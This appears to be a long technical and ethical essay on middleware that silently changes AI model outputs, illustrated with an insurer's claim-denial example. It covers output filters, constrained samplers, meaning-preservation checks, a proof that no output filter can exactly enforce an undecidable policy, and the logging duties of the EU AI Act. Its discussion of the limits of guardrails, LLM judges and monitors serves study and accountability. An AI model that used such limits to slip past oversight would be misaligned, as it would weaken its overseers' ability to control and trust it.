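Parsing and schema checks examine only the delivered output. Software that discarded the model's output and returned the same denial for every claim would pass both. Even much stricter checks on form can miss a change in meaning. Li, Rahili and Zhao constrain a model that writes scripts for a video game so that every script uses its variables correctly and, with further restrictions, finishes without an error. Under these constraints, a spell that the model would have written to heal a player might do damage instead.

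The order is only approximate because the guarantees compare different things. A corrected sampler's guarantee is about frequencies over many runs, whereas INTACT compares two versions of one command without checking whether the emitted version is correct. INTACT can therefore deliver a command with a syntax error and still meet its guarantee, even though the command fails the weakest test in the table.

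### Verified compilation

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can produce the wrong instructions without warning. The developers of the CompCert compiler have proved that this can't happen in the parts of the compiler that their proof covers. If CompCert compiles a program without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of the machine code matches or improves on a behaviour that the language allows for the source program. According to CompCert's manual, observable behaviour includes the program's input and output and how it ends, but not its running time or memory use.

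Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, explains why the theorem doesn't simply require S and T to have identical behaviours. C allows several orders of evaluation for some expressions, and a compiler has to choose one. The requirement is therefore

S is safe ⇒ for every behaviour B, if T can show B, then S can show B

S is "safe" if it never does anything undefined, such as reading past the end of a list. If S isn't safe, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about T. As Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, since it rules out only wrong code delivered without an error.

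The computer-checked proof for the C compiler CompCert covers 15 successive translation steps. Each step has its own proof that it preserves the program's behaviour, and these combine into one proof for the whole chain because the relation is transitive. Outside testers who ran random programs through C compilers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no case in which its 2011 development version produced wrong code.

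Translation validation gives the same guarantee with less to prove. Developers leave the compiler unproved and write a second program, the validator, which compares each result with its source. They need to prove only that whenever the validator returns "true", S and T behave alike. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs, so the validator has to return "false" when it can't tell, and the compiler then reports an error. This approach would suit middleware because a small checker could check the output of a large and unpredictable editor. The parser comparison that Yang and colleagues used is a similar but simpler method, and it produced a definite result for 99.98% of 32,259 Bash calls.

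Both methods need a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of which behaviours each program can have. CompCert's developers can't state a theorem about the step that prepares C files for compilation, because that step has no mathematical specification. About 10% of the compiler's algorithms remain unproved.

Prose has no formal definition of its meaning. Nothing lists the situations in which "The policy probably covers this" is true, and an underwriter and a customer may well disagree about them. Similarly, malformed JSON has no meaning under JSON's rules, so a repair has nothing to preserve, much as CompCert's guarantee doesn't cover unsafe programs. The repair may still be helpful, but evidence of that has to come from outside JSON's rules.

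### Entailment in both directions

For prose, the nearest substitute for a proof is entailment. A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. Software estimates this with a classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither).

An entailment test has to check both that the original entails the rewrite, which finds additions, and that the rewrite entails the original, which finds omissions. Suppose the insurer's model writes "We cannot pay this claim until Dr Adler's report arrives" and a filter delivers "We cannot pay this claim". The original implies that the insurer can't pay at present, so the first check may well approve the edit. The edit fails the second check because the delivered sentence doesn't mention a report.

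Embedding similarity is a common alternative, which turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. Texts on the same subject tend to score highly even when they make different claims. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes software that rewrites texts to make them less emotionally charged. Average similarity barely differed between its "balanced" setting (0.846) and its "cool" setting (0.827). But the share of rewrites labelled as entailment fell from 95.1% to 27.8%, because the cool setting added supplementary text. The paper still treats the meaning as preserved, since only 3.6% of the cool rewrites contradicted the original. That conclusion is too generous if a reader would take the additions for part of the original.

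Gong and colleagues compared both tests with human judgement. Annotators saw 100 rewritten answers beside the originals and decided whether each pair contained the same amount of actionable information. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Test | Rewrites accepted | Altered rewrites among them | Precision | Unaltered rewrites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions | 60 | 6 | 90.0% | 21 of 75 |
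| Embedding similarity above 0.8 | 60 | 7 | 88.3% | 22 of 75 |

Precision is the share of accepted rewrites that the annotators also considered unaltered. The entailment test's precision is 90.0%, so it would pass 100 altered outputs in every thousand it accepts, compared with 117 for embedding similarity. The two tests differ by a single rewrite, so this experiment doesn't show that entailment is better. With only 60 accepted rewrites, the true number for entailment could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 200.

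Precision also depends on how often the editor goes wrong. The annotators judged a quarter of these rewrites to be altered. A test with the same error rates would pass about 3 altered outputs per thousand accepted if the editor altered one text in a hundred, and about 250 if it altered half. A vendor therefore can't measure precision on one editor and promise the same precision for another. The annotators' question also covered less than meaning, since a rewrite could change "may" to "will" and still contain all the same instructions.

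*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) uses changes of that kind to test another popular check, asking a language model whether a rewrite keeps the meaning. Kaliutau made one deliberate change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly". Four models judged two versions of each passage, one with only that change and one in which another call to a model had also reworded everything except the changed sentence. The table gives the number of wrong approvals.

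| Judge | Change alone | Everything else reworded | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Model judges approved the same altered sentence far more often when the text around it had also changed. In one case DeepSeek flagged a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" but still approved the passage. Giving the judge a checklist covering qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and causes removed most of the errors. A deployer that already uses a model as a judge could add such a checklist with almost no extra effort.

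Rewording may not be the whole explanation, because 20 of the 24 rewrites that Kaliutau reviewed seemed to change the meaning in some further way. These changes gave the judges more reason to reject the rewrites, so they don't excuse the approvals. Kaliutau also didn't test accurate paraphrases of whole passages, so we don't know how many good rewrites the checklist would reject.

### Policies that no filter can enforce perfectly

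Better tests can reduce these errors, but for some rules no test can eliminate them. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove this for filters that inspect a model's output. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts and call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes all others. When the model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always correctly determines whether a text is forbidden.

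Half of the proof is short, because an exact filter would itself be an algorithm that decides the policy. If the policy is undecidable, every filter must also be wrong about infinitely many texts. If a filter were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of those exceptions would correct it, and the policy would be decidable. So a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

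Many policies about programs are undecidable because of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under the theorem, if a property of the results that programs return holds for some programs and not others, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it holds. Amer and colleagues prove a version about the actions programs take, since a program can delete a folder without ever returning a result.

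No filter can correctly tell, for every program, whether it deletes a file. For any program p, one can write a new program that simulates p, without letting it touch any real files, and then deletes a file if the simulation ends. The new program deletes a file exactly when p stops, so such a filter could be used to tell whether any given program stops. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules that out.

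The same theorem limits checks on preserved meaning, because they concern a program's behaviour. No checker can correctly decide, for every possible edit, whether the edited program does the same thing as the one the model emitted. This is why Leroy's validators must be allowed to return "false" when they can't confirm that it does.

Amer and colleagues take care to say what their result leaves possible:

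- A filter for a fixed list of banned phrases can be exact.
- Real models stop at some maximum length, and for each limit an exact filter exists in principle, although no general method can construct all of these filters.
- A monitor that sees every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can exactly enforce a ban on particular actions.
- Errors can be extremely rare in ordinary use, because the theorem counts texts and doesn't consider how often they occur.

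The theorem doesn't settle much about prose either. A rule such as "no misleading summaries" doesn't define a set of texts until somebody specifies which summaries count as misleading, and that specification determines whether software can enforce the rule. For example, the insurer could require the delivered decision to be the same word as the one the model emitted, which a program can check exactly by comparing two strings.

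### Weaker properties that software can check

A developer can rule out many of the failures in earlier sections without any general test of meaning.

One such property is that valid input passes through unchanged. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can suppress another program's actions or insert new ones. They require soundness, meaning that the output obeys the policy, and transparency, meaning that the monitor preserves the meaning of anything that already obeyed it. Without transparency, a monitor could enforce any policy by always producing the same harmless output, just as constant denials would satisfy the insurer's schema. They also define a looser version, in which the output may differ from the input if the two are equivalent under a relation chosen beforehand. For example, closing a file once could be equivalent to closing it twice.

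To test a repair program for transparency, a developer can run thousands of valid outputs through it and look for changes. This test could have exposed the AtomCode rule that mistook Python code for a Windows path, because the model's JSON was valid. It would also have flagged the rule's useful corrections to real paths, which the developer would have to document as deliberate exceptions.

Another useful property is idempotence, which means that a second pass changes nothing. This matters because a host and a harness may both run the same repair. In *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK*, Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues studied sanitizers, functions that make text safe to display on a web page. One of them turns "&" into the code "&#38;". If it runs twice, it also encodes the "&" in that code, and the reader sees "&#38;" on the page instead of "&".

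BEK is a small language for writing such functions. It translates each one into a machine that reads text one character at a time. For these machines, algorithms can determine exactly whether a second pass changes anything, whether two functions always give the same output, and whether their order matters. About 79% of the functions that Hooimeijer and colleagues examined were idempotent, meaning that a second pass changed nothing, but only 28.6% gave the same result in either order. Checking whether order mattered for all the Internet Explorer filters took less than two seconds. *Certified Symbolic Finite Transducers* (Kan and Lin, 2025) formalises the theory behind these machines.

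The order of guardrails matters too. Suppose a hospital uses one filter to replace names with a tag and another to correct answers against a patient's file. If the correction runs first, it changes "Kevin" to "Jane" and the mask then hides the name. If the mask runs first, the correction may replace the tag with "Jane" and disclose the name. BEK's exact checks wouldn't work on a language model that rewrites text, but the hospital could run both orders on sample answers. Idempotence alone is a weak guarantee, since a filter that changed every decision to "deny" would be idempotent.

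A stricter property is that the software refuses uncertain cases. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) applies this to shell commands. The harness may run a command without asking the user only if it interprets every character exactly as every supported shell would. The proposed test takes each approved form of command, inserts every control character and unusual space at every boundary between its parts, and checks that no command moves from "ask" to "allow". The drawback is that the harness asks users to approve more odd but harmless commands. The paper reports that its own harness doesn't yet satisfy the rule, which suggests that the rule is hard to follow in full. INTACT's refusals follow the same principle.

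Refusal could also help where masking leaves no original text to compare. The insurer could have the sampler stop whenever the permitted tokens have less than, say, half the probability at the decision field. On the claim with missing papers they have 40%, so the claim would go to a person instead of becoming a denial. The rule should apply only to decision fields, because the permitted tokens often have a tiny share of the probability at an opening brace.

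### What vendors promise

In their documentation, vendors make firm promises about the form of the output but say much less about its meaning. OpenRouter tells developers that they will "receive valid, parseable JSON", but it also says on the same page that the plugin "attempts" a repair and that some responses may be beyond repair. It doesn't say there whether the repaired values are the ones the model wrote. OpenAI's promise also covers only the schema. AWS and Microsoft warn that their filters can make mistakes.

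This caution is reasonable, but customers may still read "valid" as "correct". A customer who needs a promise about meaning can ask for one in the contract. Amer and colleagues sensibly recommend that the wording name the rule and the outputs it covers, separate proven claims from measured ones, and state a tolerated error rate for any rule that depends on meaning.

For the insurer's repair service, the contract could require that valid JSON passes unchanged, that the software never fills in a missing decision and that it rejects truncated responses. Both sides can test all three. For a filter that rewrites letters, the contract could allow the meaning to change in at most 5 letters per thousand. Two claims handlers would check this by comparing a random sample of letters with the model's originals. If they found no change in meaning among 600 letters, the insurer could be about 95% confident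 that the filter was within the limit.

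## Whether an unrecorded change hides who decided

Few customers have a contract like the one proposed for the letter filter, and much middleware keeps no record of what it changes. One argument against this practice is that it hides who made a decision. It has four steps:

1. Middleware sometimes determines the outcome.
2. Without a guarantee or a record, the delivered output does not show this.
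3. Observers then credit or blame the model or its user.
4. So the party whose choice settled the outcome escapes scrutiny.

The insurer's claim with missing papers supports most of this, but the conclusion needs narrowing, partly because "who decided" can refer to several things.

### Causing, authorising, explaining and paying

People often treat responsibility and liability as the same thing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out. Someone can have at least four different relations to the denial:

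| Relation to the denial | Who has it if the sampler blocked "insufficient evidence" |
|---|---|
| Causing it | The mask, the model's preference for "deny" over "approve", and the customer who left out the papers |
| Having authority over it | The head of claims, who approved a list of two decisions |
| Owing an explanation of it | The insurer |
| Being liable for it | Whoever has to pay under the law or a contract |

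A program can cause the denial but cannot intend it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) return to a 1996 essay in which one of them, Helen Nissenbaum, compared blaming a computer for a harm to blaming a bullet for a shooting. The bullet helps cause the shooting but intends nothing. Under the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, which Cooper and colleagues use, an actor is accountable if it has to explain and justify itself to a forum that can question it, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. The forum for a denied claim could be the customer, a regulator or a journalist.

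Deciding ordinarily combines the first two relations, because someone with authority makes a choice that settles the matter. Some silent changes therefore have no decider. A fault in an inference engine could cause a borderline claim to be denied without anyone choosing that result, much as the vLLM bug changed the price of a food order. Without a record, the customer can't find out that the denial was an accident, and will probably assume that someone or something weighed the claim.

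### Whether the software settled the claim

The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. If the model outputs "insufficient evidence" and a repair rule replaces that with "deny", the rule is clearly a cause of the denial by this test.

With the sampler, the masked system denies 625 of every 1,000 incomplete claims. The model would have denied 250 of them without the mask. The other 375 denials replace abstentions, which is easiest to see in a sampler that draws again whenever the model picks a blocked answer. The mask therefore caused 60% of the denials, but nobody can tell which ones. A customer whose claim was denied could show only that the mask probably caused the denial.

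The test works poorly when either of two rules would have been enough on its own. Suppose the insurer's repair rule turns unlisted values into "deny", and its web page also prints "Denied" for anything that isn't an approval. If the insurer removed either rule, the customer would still read the same word, so whoever wrote each rule could truthfully say that it made no difference. *Designing Responsibility*, by the political theorist Thompson (2017), calls this the excuse from alternative cause and notes that it would clear everybody in turn. The remedy is to count an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient cause been present, which makes both rules causes of the denial.

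Thompson also distinguishes one cause among many from the cause that people cite. Which cause they cite depends partly on what they expect of each other. Insurers receive incomplete claims every day, so it is reasonable to cite the list that had no entry for them, even though the missing papers were also a cause.

Middleware can therefore determine an outcome, and the letter usually won't show it, although a tag such as "{NAME}" does show that a filter has acted. A standing rule also leaves evidence outside the letter, since anyone who reads the insurer's schema can tell that no claim will receive a third answer. But customers don't see the schema, and it can't show what the model would have answered on a particular claim.

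Accuracy statistics can hide the rule even from the insurer. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94%. As long as it meets that figure, its developers can dismiss each mistake as expected. If 5% of the insurer's claims are incomplete and the model judges all the others correctly, the 95% accuracy makes the errors look like a good model's occasional mistakes, even though the same list causes all of them.

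### Where the blame goes

The insurer might have a claims handler approve each letter as a safeguard. The handler's screen shows the decision "deny" and a plausible reason. If the denial later proves wrong, the handler is on record as having approved it.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the nearest human operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator can absorb the blame for a failure over which that person had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early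 news coverage concentrated on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that this account left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored recurring trouble with a clogged filter.

The claims handler is in a similar position, able to stop the letter but given no sign that they should. Elish's concept explains why a particular person can get blame they mostly don't deserve. It doesn't cover a fully automatic process, which has no operator. In that case, people are likely to blame the model, a problem Nissenbaum called the computer as scapegoat.

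Experiments on messaging give some idea of how people divide blame between a person and an AI. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, had 113 students chat by phone with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers and following a script. After some small talk, each pair had ten minutes to agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. Some students used WhatsApp and others used Google Allo, an app that offered ready-made replies written by AI. The partner either cooperated or refused to agree. Each student then divided 100% of the responsibility for the result between the people involved and, in the Allo groups, the AI. Hohenstein and Jung analysed 98 conversations. The average shares for the failed ones were:

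| Who received the blame | WhatsApp (24 students) | Allo (24 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The partner | 83.5% | 64.0% |
| The student | 16.5% | 20.1% |
| The AI | Not an option | 15.8% |

The AI's 15.8% share of the blame is the remainder after the other two shares. A few students gave it a great deal of blame, so Hohenstein and Jung also report a trimmed average of 7.5%, which leaves out the highest and lowest fifths of the answers. The plausible range for that average is about 2% to 19%. When the conversation succeeded, the AI's share was not clearly different from zero.

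The partner caused every failure and never used any of the suggested replies. The students knew that an AI was present, and some blamed it for a refusal it had no part in. This reverses Elish's pattern, because blame fell on the machine instead of a person.

The groups were small, and the two apps differed in more than their suggestions. The Allo students also had a third box to fill in, which alone could have led them to assign less blame to their partner. Those whose conversations went well put very little in that box, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but they also had no failure to assign blame for.

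*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports a later pair of studies, which found that readers treat a message as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character when it is labelled as AI-assisted. The label therefore reduces both how much a warm message helps the sender's reputation and how much a cold one harms it.

Both papers suggest that people adjust their judgement when they know that software took part. People who don't know would have no reason to adjust it, but this is an inference because neither paper tested a hidden change. A direct test would give people the same denial letter, tell half of them about the two-value list, and ask everyone whom they blame. The results also suggest that naming the wrong software could do harm. If a page credits "our AI assessor" with a sentence that a filter rewrote, readers may blame the insurer less and the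 model more, even though the model wrote something else.

Engineers and their tools make similar mistakes. The clearest measurement comes from an automated judge that blamed the model for 97 of 102 failed commands, when the path had caused 56. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that control a computer's mouse and keyboard, compared what each model asked for with what the application received. When Gemini asked to scroll down by five clicks of the wheel, its harness scrolled up by 600. All six repetitions of the scrolling test failed, and anyone who saw only that score would have concluded that Gemini couldn't scroll, but all six passed after the harness was corrected.

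Even the model can attribute a failure to its own mistake when it can't see what changed. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a case in which a stray control marker became part of the name of a file-reading tool, and the harness rejected the name. The model, gpt-oss-120b, couldn't see the marker and concluded that it had used the tool wrongly. After a retry failed, it ran a search instead of reading the lines it had meant to read.

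People who blame the wrong part of a system try to fix the wrong thing. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that operators may retain a faulty memory and retrain the model instead, or tighten an output filter when they should control what the agent retrieves. It adds that users can't contest a result properly if they don't know what produced it. The insurer's customer may think the model decided against the claim and write a long letter about the evidence, when sending Dr Adler's report would have been enough.

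### Why the decision is hard to locate

Even after the right layer is identified, it may be unclear which person to question. Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Nissenbaum applied the idea to software and noted that the most visible causes of a mishap are often far from where people made the decision.

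The two-value list could easily have such a history. Years ago, a database designer created codes for "approve" and "deny". A developer copied them into the schema, a supplier built the sampler that enforces it, and a manager approved the system after tests on complete claims. Each of them did something fairly reasonable, and nobody decided to deny people whose papers were missing. A perfect record of the claim would show that the mask changed the answer, but not which of the four people was responsible. Better logging therefore can't solve the problem of many hands.

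Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), considers cases in which there may be nobody responsible for what a machine does. On this view, people can be responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or prevent. Matthias gives the example of an elevator system that adapts to traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour.

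A learned model that rewrites letters may create a responsibility gap, but the insurer's list doesn't. Matthias contrasts learning machines with ordinary programs, whose "coder" writes every statement and can rightly be held responsible for the result. The developer of the insurer's schema couldn't predict whether the model would return "approve" or "deny" on a given claim, but could be certain that it would never return "insufficient evidence". A silent change can therefore make it seem that there is a responsibility gap when there isn't. The denial looks like the unpredictable behaviour of a learning machine, although a person excluded the better answer in a line of code. Matthias is too optimistic in claiming that programmers can always identify errors in ordinary code, since developers took months to find the vLLM fault.

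A misquotation raises a different problem, because the insurer may know exactly who did what and still present the words as someone else's. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Goffman (1981) argued that everyday terms such as "speaker" are too crude for analysing talk. According to the EMCA Wiki, a reference site on the study of conversation, he divided the speaker into three roles: the animator produces the utterance, the author selects the words, and the principal is the one whose beliefs or position the words express. *Interactive Footing* (2007) applies these roles to a story in which Ann repeats a remark by her husband, Don. Ann is the animator, but Don has to answer for the remark as its author.

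On the insurer's page headed "What our AI assessor found", the website is the animator and the heading presents the model as the author. The insurer is the principal, because the page states the insurer's position on the claim. When a filter changes "The policy probably covers this" to "The policy does not cover this", the model is no longer the author of that sentence, but the heading still credits the model. It is as if Ann had altered the remark and left Don to defend it. In the sampler's case, authorship is shared, because the person who wrote the list supplied the two words and the model chose between them.

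Goffman's roles explain how a reader can be wrong about who wrote the words but right about which company stands behind them. They don't settle who should be held responsible for the denial, and the insurer is the principal both before and after the edit.

### If the deployer answers for everything

A defender of the insurer could reply that the insurer is still responsible for the denial. It chose the model, the sampler, the repair rules and the filter, it earns money from the result, and it has a contract with the customer. The insurer owes the customer an explanation and any compensation whichever component produced the denial, so the customer doesn't need to know what each component did.

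This is right about the customer's claim against the insurer, and it defeats any version of the argument in which nobody is accountable. But an explanation is only useful if it is true. If the insurer's staff believe that the model weighed the evidence, they will sincerely tell the customer something false, and will probably look for a better model when they should be changing the schema.

According to Thompson, holding only the organisation responsible also gives the people who could have prevented the harm less reason to do so, because its members are either all equally to blame or all excused. In the insurer's case, identifying the person who can add a third decision is more important than naming the company.

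Sometimes the deployer didn't choose the change, as with the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5. Under Thompson's standard, ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. To be responsible, an executive need not have foreseen the exact mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. An insurer that installs a repair package known to fill in missing values therefore has a poor excuse when the package fills in a decision. It has a much better excuse if its provider secretly weakens some answers, and in that case the provider escapes scrutiny.

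Thompson proposes making named people responsible for an organisation's design, choosing people who know enough to spot its faults and are independent enough to report them. The insurer could put one person in charge of its permitted values, defaults and filters. If the system kept denying incomplete claims, everyone would know whom to ask, even if many people had contributed to the fault.

### If the model's output is only a draft

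The model arguably made no decision for middleware to override. The insurer never gave it authority over claims, and a 60% chance of writing "insufficient evidence" is even less like a decision than a written answer is. The sampler blocks those words before they are written, so there is no text to override. On this view, the delivered decision is the only one made on the claim, and the earlier steps are preparation for it.

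The objection is right that the model doesn't decide, but this helps the argument more than it harms it. If the model never decides, everyone who attributes the denial to it is mistaken, including customers who read that the AI "found" against them. The choice that mattered was to allow only two outcomes for every claim. The head of claims made that choice by approving the list, perhaps without thinking of missing papers. Thompson counts omissions as possible grounds for responsibility, so the head of claims may still be responsible despite the oversight.

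A silent change often hides a decision that a person made in advance for thousands of claims at once, so the argument should drop the idea that such a change hides the model's decision.

### If a log would be enough

A log may seem a better safeguard than a guarantee that edits preserve a letter's meaning, since nobody can prove that they do. The insurer could store the model's output, the letter the customer received and the version of each program that ran in between, and anyone investigating a complaint could compare them. If investigators can tell from these records who decided, a guarantee only adds expense.

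For tracing a decision, this is mostly true, and the argument already allows for it by requiring a guarantee or a record. But the log has to contain the right things. A sampler produces only one text, so it also has to record how much probability it blocked. A log of commands and results is not enough either. In the company sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, every parse error that the path had caused was presented to the agent as an error in the agent's own text, so an investigator reading those logs would have found the wrong cause.

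A log also comes too late for some harms. It can show why an agent deleted a year of claims, but it can't restore them. Software that refuses truncated commands would have prevented the deletion. Guarantees of this kind serve a partly different purpose from logs, and they can leave the decision hidden. For example, the insurer's output may always fit the schema while nobody records what the schema excluded.

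### If clerks and editors do the same

Human decisions also pass through intermediaries. A minister signs a letter that three officials drafted, and an interpreter may deliver a speech that a speechwriter wrote for someone else. No one records every revision, yet people rightly attribute the words to whoever adopts them. It would seem arbitrary to require a fuller record of the changes made by a JSON parser than of those made by a private secretary.

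The comparison holds whenever someone with authority reads the final text and can refuse it. If the head of claims read every denial with the full file at hand and signed it, the denial would be that person's decision, however the software had changed the draft. The insurer's handler doesn't meet this condition, because the screen never shows that an answer was missing. A fully automatic process doesn't meet it either, because nobody reads the letter before it goes to the customer.

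A clerk who secretly changed "insufficient evidence" to "deny" after the manager had signed would be falsifying the file, but the insurer could at least ask the clerk why. A repair rule can make the same change without anyone intending to deceive, and repeat it on every similar claim until somebody notices. Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980 with public officials in mind. Software isn't the essential problem, because an unrecorded edit by a person can hide who made a decision just as well.

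Suppose that middleware can change a decision, no guarantee rules out the change, no record shows it, and nobody with authority and the full file reviews the result. People outside the system then can't tell whether the model's answer, somebody's rule or an accident determined the result, and the evidence on blame suggests that they will often question the wrong one. Someone can still be responsible for a change that nobody has discovered. The head of claims, for example, is answerable for the two-value list, but customers can't ask why it has no third value until they know that the list exists.

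## Records and laws that assign the decision

A good record of the claim with missing papers would show how the two-value list affected the decision. Several laws already hold the insurer responsible for a denial, or soon will, but they differ in how much of that record they would reveal.

### What the record has to contain

A record can show who made the decision as long as it holds the model's original output, every later change, the delivered output and any notice that somebody received. For each change, the record needs the name and version of the component that made it, because a repair package may behave differently after an update. It also needs the name of whoever approved the rule behind the change.

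A constructed entry for that claim could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for claim 4471 |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, host and sampler settings |
| Blocked before output | Sampler 3.2 with schema "claims-7" blocked 60% of the probability at "decision"; first draw, rejected: "insufficient evidence"; the head of claims approved the list |
| Emitted output | `{"decision": "deny", "amount": 0, "reason": "No report from Dr Adler supports this claim"}` |
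| Change 1 | Privacy filter 1.8 replaced "Adler" with "{NAME}"; the data protection officer approved the rule |
| Change 2 | Customer page 5.0 printed "Denied" for "deny" and left out the amount; the head of customer service approved the layout |
| Delivered output | "Denied. No report from Dr {NAME} supports this claim." |
| Notice | Customer: a visible tag in place of the name, nothing about the list. Claims handler: none |

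An ordinary log would lack the second row. Some samplers draw a token first and check it afterwards, and these could save the tokens they reject. If the rejected token is too short to identify the answer, the software can let the model finish it without the mask and store the result as undelivered text. This takes a few extra tokens per claim and would let the insurer see which denials had replaced an abstention. A sampler that masks before it draws can record only the 60%.

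A component logs only the edits its programmer anticipated, so recording accidental changes also requires a copy of what each component received. The witness program from Yang and colleagues can supply this copy for shell commands.

### What tracing tools keep

OpenTelemetry is an open project that gives programmers common names for what their software records about a request, so that logs from different programs can be read together. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to language models and still has the status "Development". OpenTelemetry asks existing tools not to switch to the newer conventions by default, so two tools may record the same event under different names. The project's attribute list has fields for a model's input and output messages, and OpenTelemetry has moved those fields to a separate collection for generative AI.

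Tools normally leave those fields empty unless a developer turns them on. Greptime (2026) shows how to connect OpenAI's Python library to the tracing system with one line of code, but notes that developers must explicitly enable the capture of prompts and answers. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway (software that passes requests on to model providers), describes an optional event that can hold the whole exchange, though some programming languages don't support it yet. With the default settings, the insurer's trace could show that a model answered at 10:42 but not what it answered.

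Even with capture on, a single copy of the output doesn't show where on the path it was captured. A copy made in the insurer's own program contains whatever the host returned. If the host had already repaired the JSON, the trace would record the repaired text as the model's output. Developers can add their own fields, so the insurer could store the whole entry for claim 4471 in this system, but an auditor might then find different field names at every company.

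Bedrock and Guardrails AI log what their own filters caught, while OpenRouter, a gateway, kept no responses from its repair analysis.

### What it costs to keep the record

The records need little storage if the insurer is selective about what it saves. At 2 kilobytes an entry, 10,000 claims a day add up to about 7 gigabytes a year. The blocked share at the decision field is a single number, whereas saving the probability of each of 100,000 tokens at every step would take about 20 megabytes for a 50-token answer, or 200 gigabytes a day, and almost none of it would ever be useful.

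Privacy is the more serious problem. The filter removed Dr Adler's name from the customer's page, but the log still contains it. A collection of everything that filters have removed is a tempting target for a thief or a curious employee. Article 5 of the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, requires companies to hold no more personal data than necessary and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It also requires them to be able to show that they handled the data lawfully and fairly. An insurer could reasonably meet both requirements by keeping the emitted text in a separate store that few employees can open, and deleting it when the time for disputes has passed.

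Storing a hash instead of the text would be a poor compromise here. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from a text, and it shows whether the text changed but not how. It also wouldn't hide much, since anyone could compute the hashes for "approve" and "deny" and see which matched.

The record can also preserve text that a guardrail correctly blocked, such as instructions for making a poison. For most blocked answers, it is probably enough to keep the filter version, the rule and the score, plus the full text of a small sample so staff can check for false alarms. The case for keeping everything is much stronger for insurance claims, because the model's original text is rarely dangerous and a customer may need it to contest the result.

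### Logs and explanations under the EU AI Act

Most of the record-keeping duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, apply to "high-risk" systems, whose uses are listed in Annex III. A private insurer's claims system probably isn't among them, because the entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies and doesn't mention claims. The same software would be covered if a public health fund used it to decide who receives benefits.

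The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, postponed most of the duties. For systems listed in Annex III, the position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it logs events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
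| Agree in writing on the information and access that a component's supplier must give (Article 25) | Provider and supplier | 2 December 2027 |
| Tell people that the system helps to make decisions about them (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Explain the system's role in a decision on request (Article 86) | Deployer | 2 August 2026, though this is open to argument |

The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that a type of system that lawfully reached the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the new obligations, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A fund that starts using the two-value list today might therefore have no duty to log its effects for more than three years. The exemption could also discourage the provider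 from repairing the list by adding a third decision, because if that counted as a significant change, the provider would have to meet all the high-risk rules at once.

The logging duty is also fairly vague. Article 12 requires logging of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A fund that logged the time, version and delivered decision could argue that it complied, even though its log would not record the abstention.

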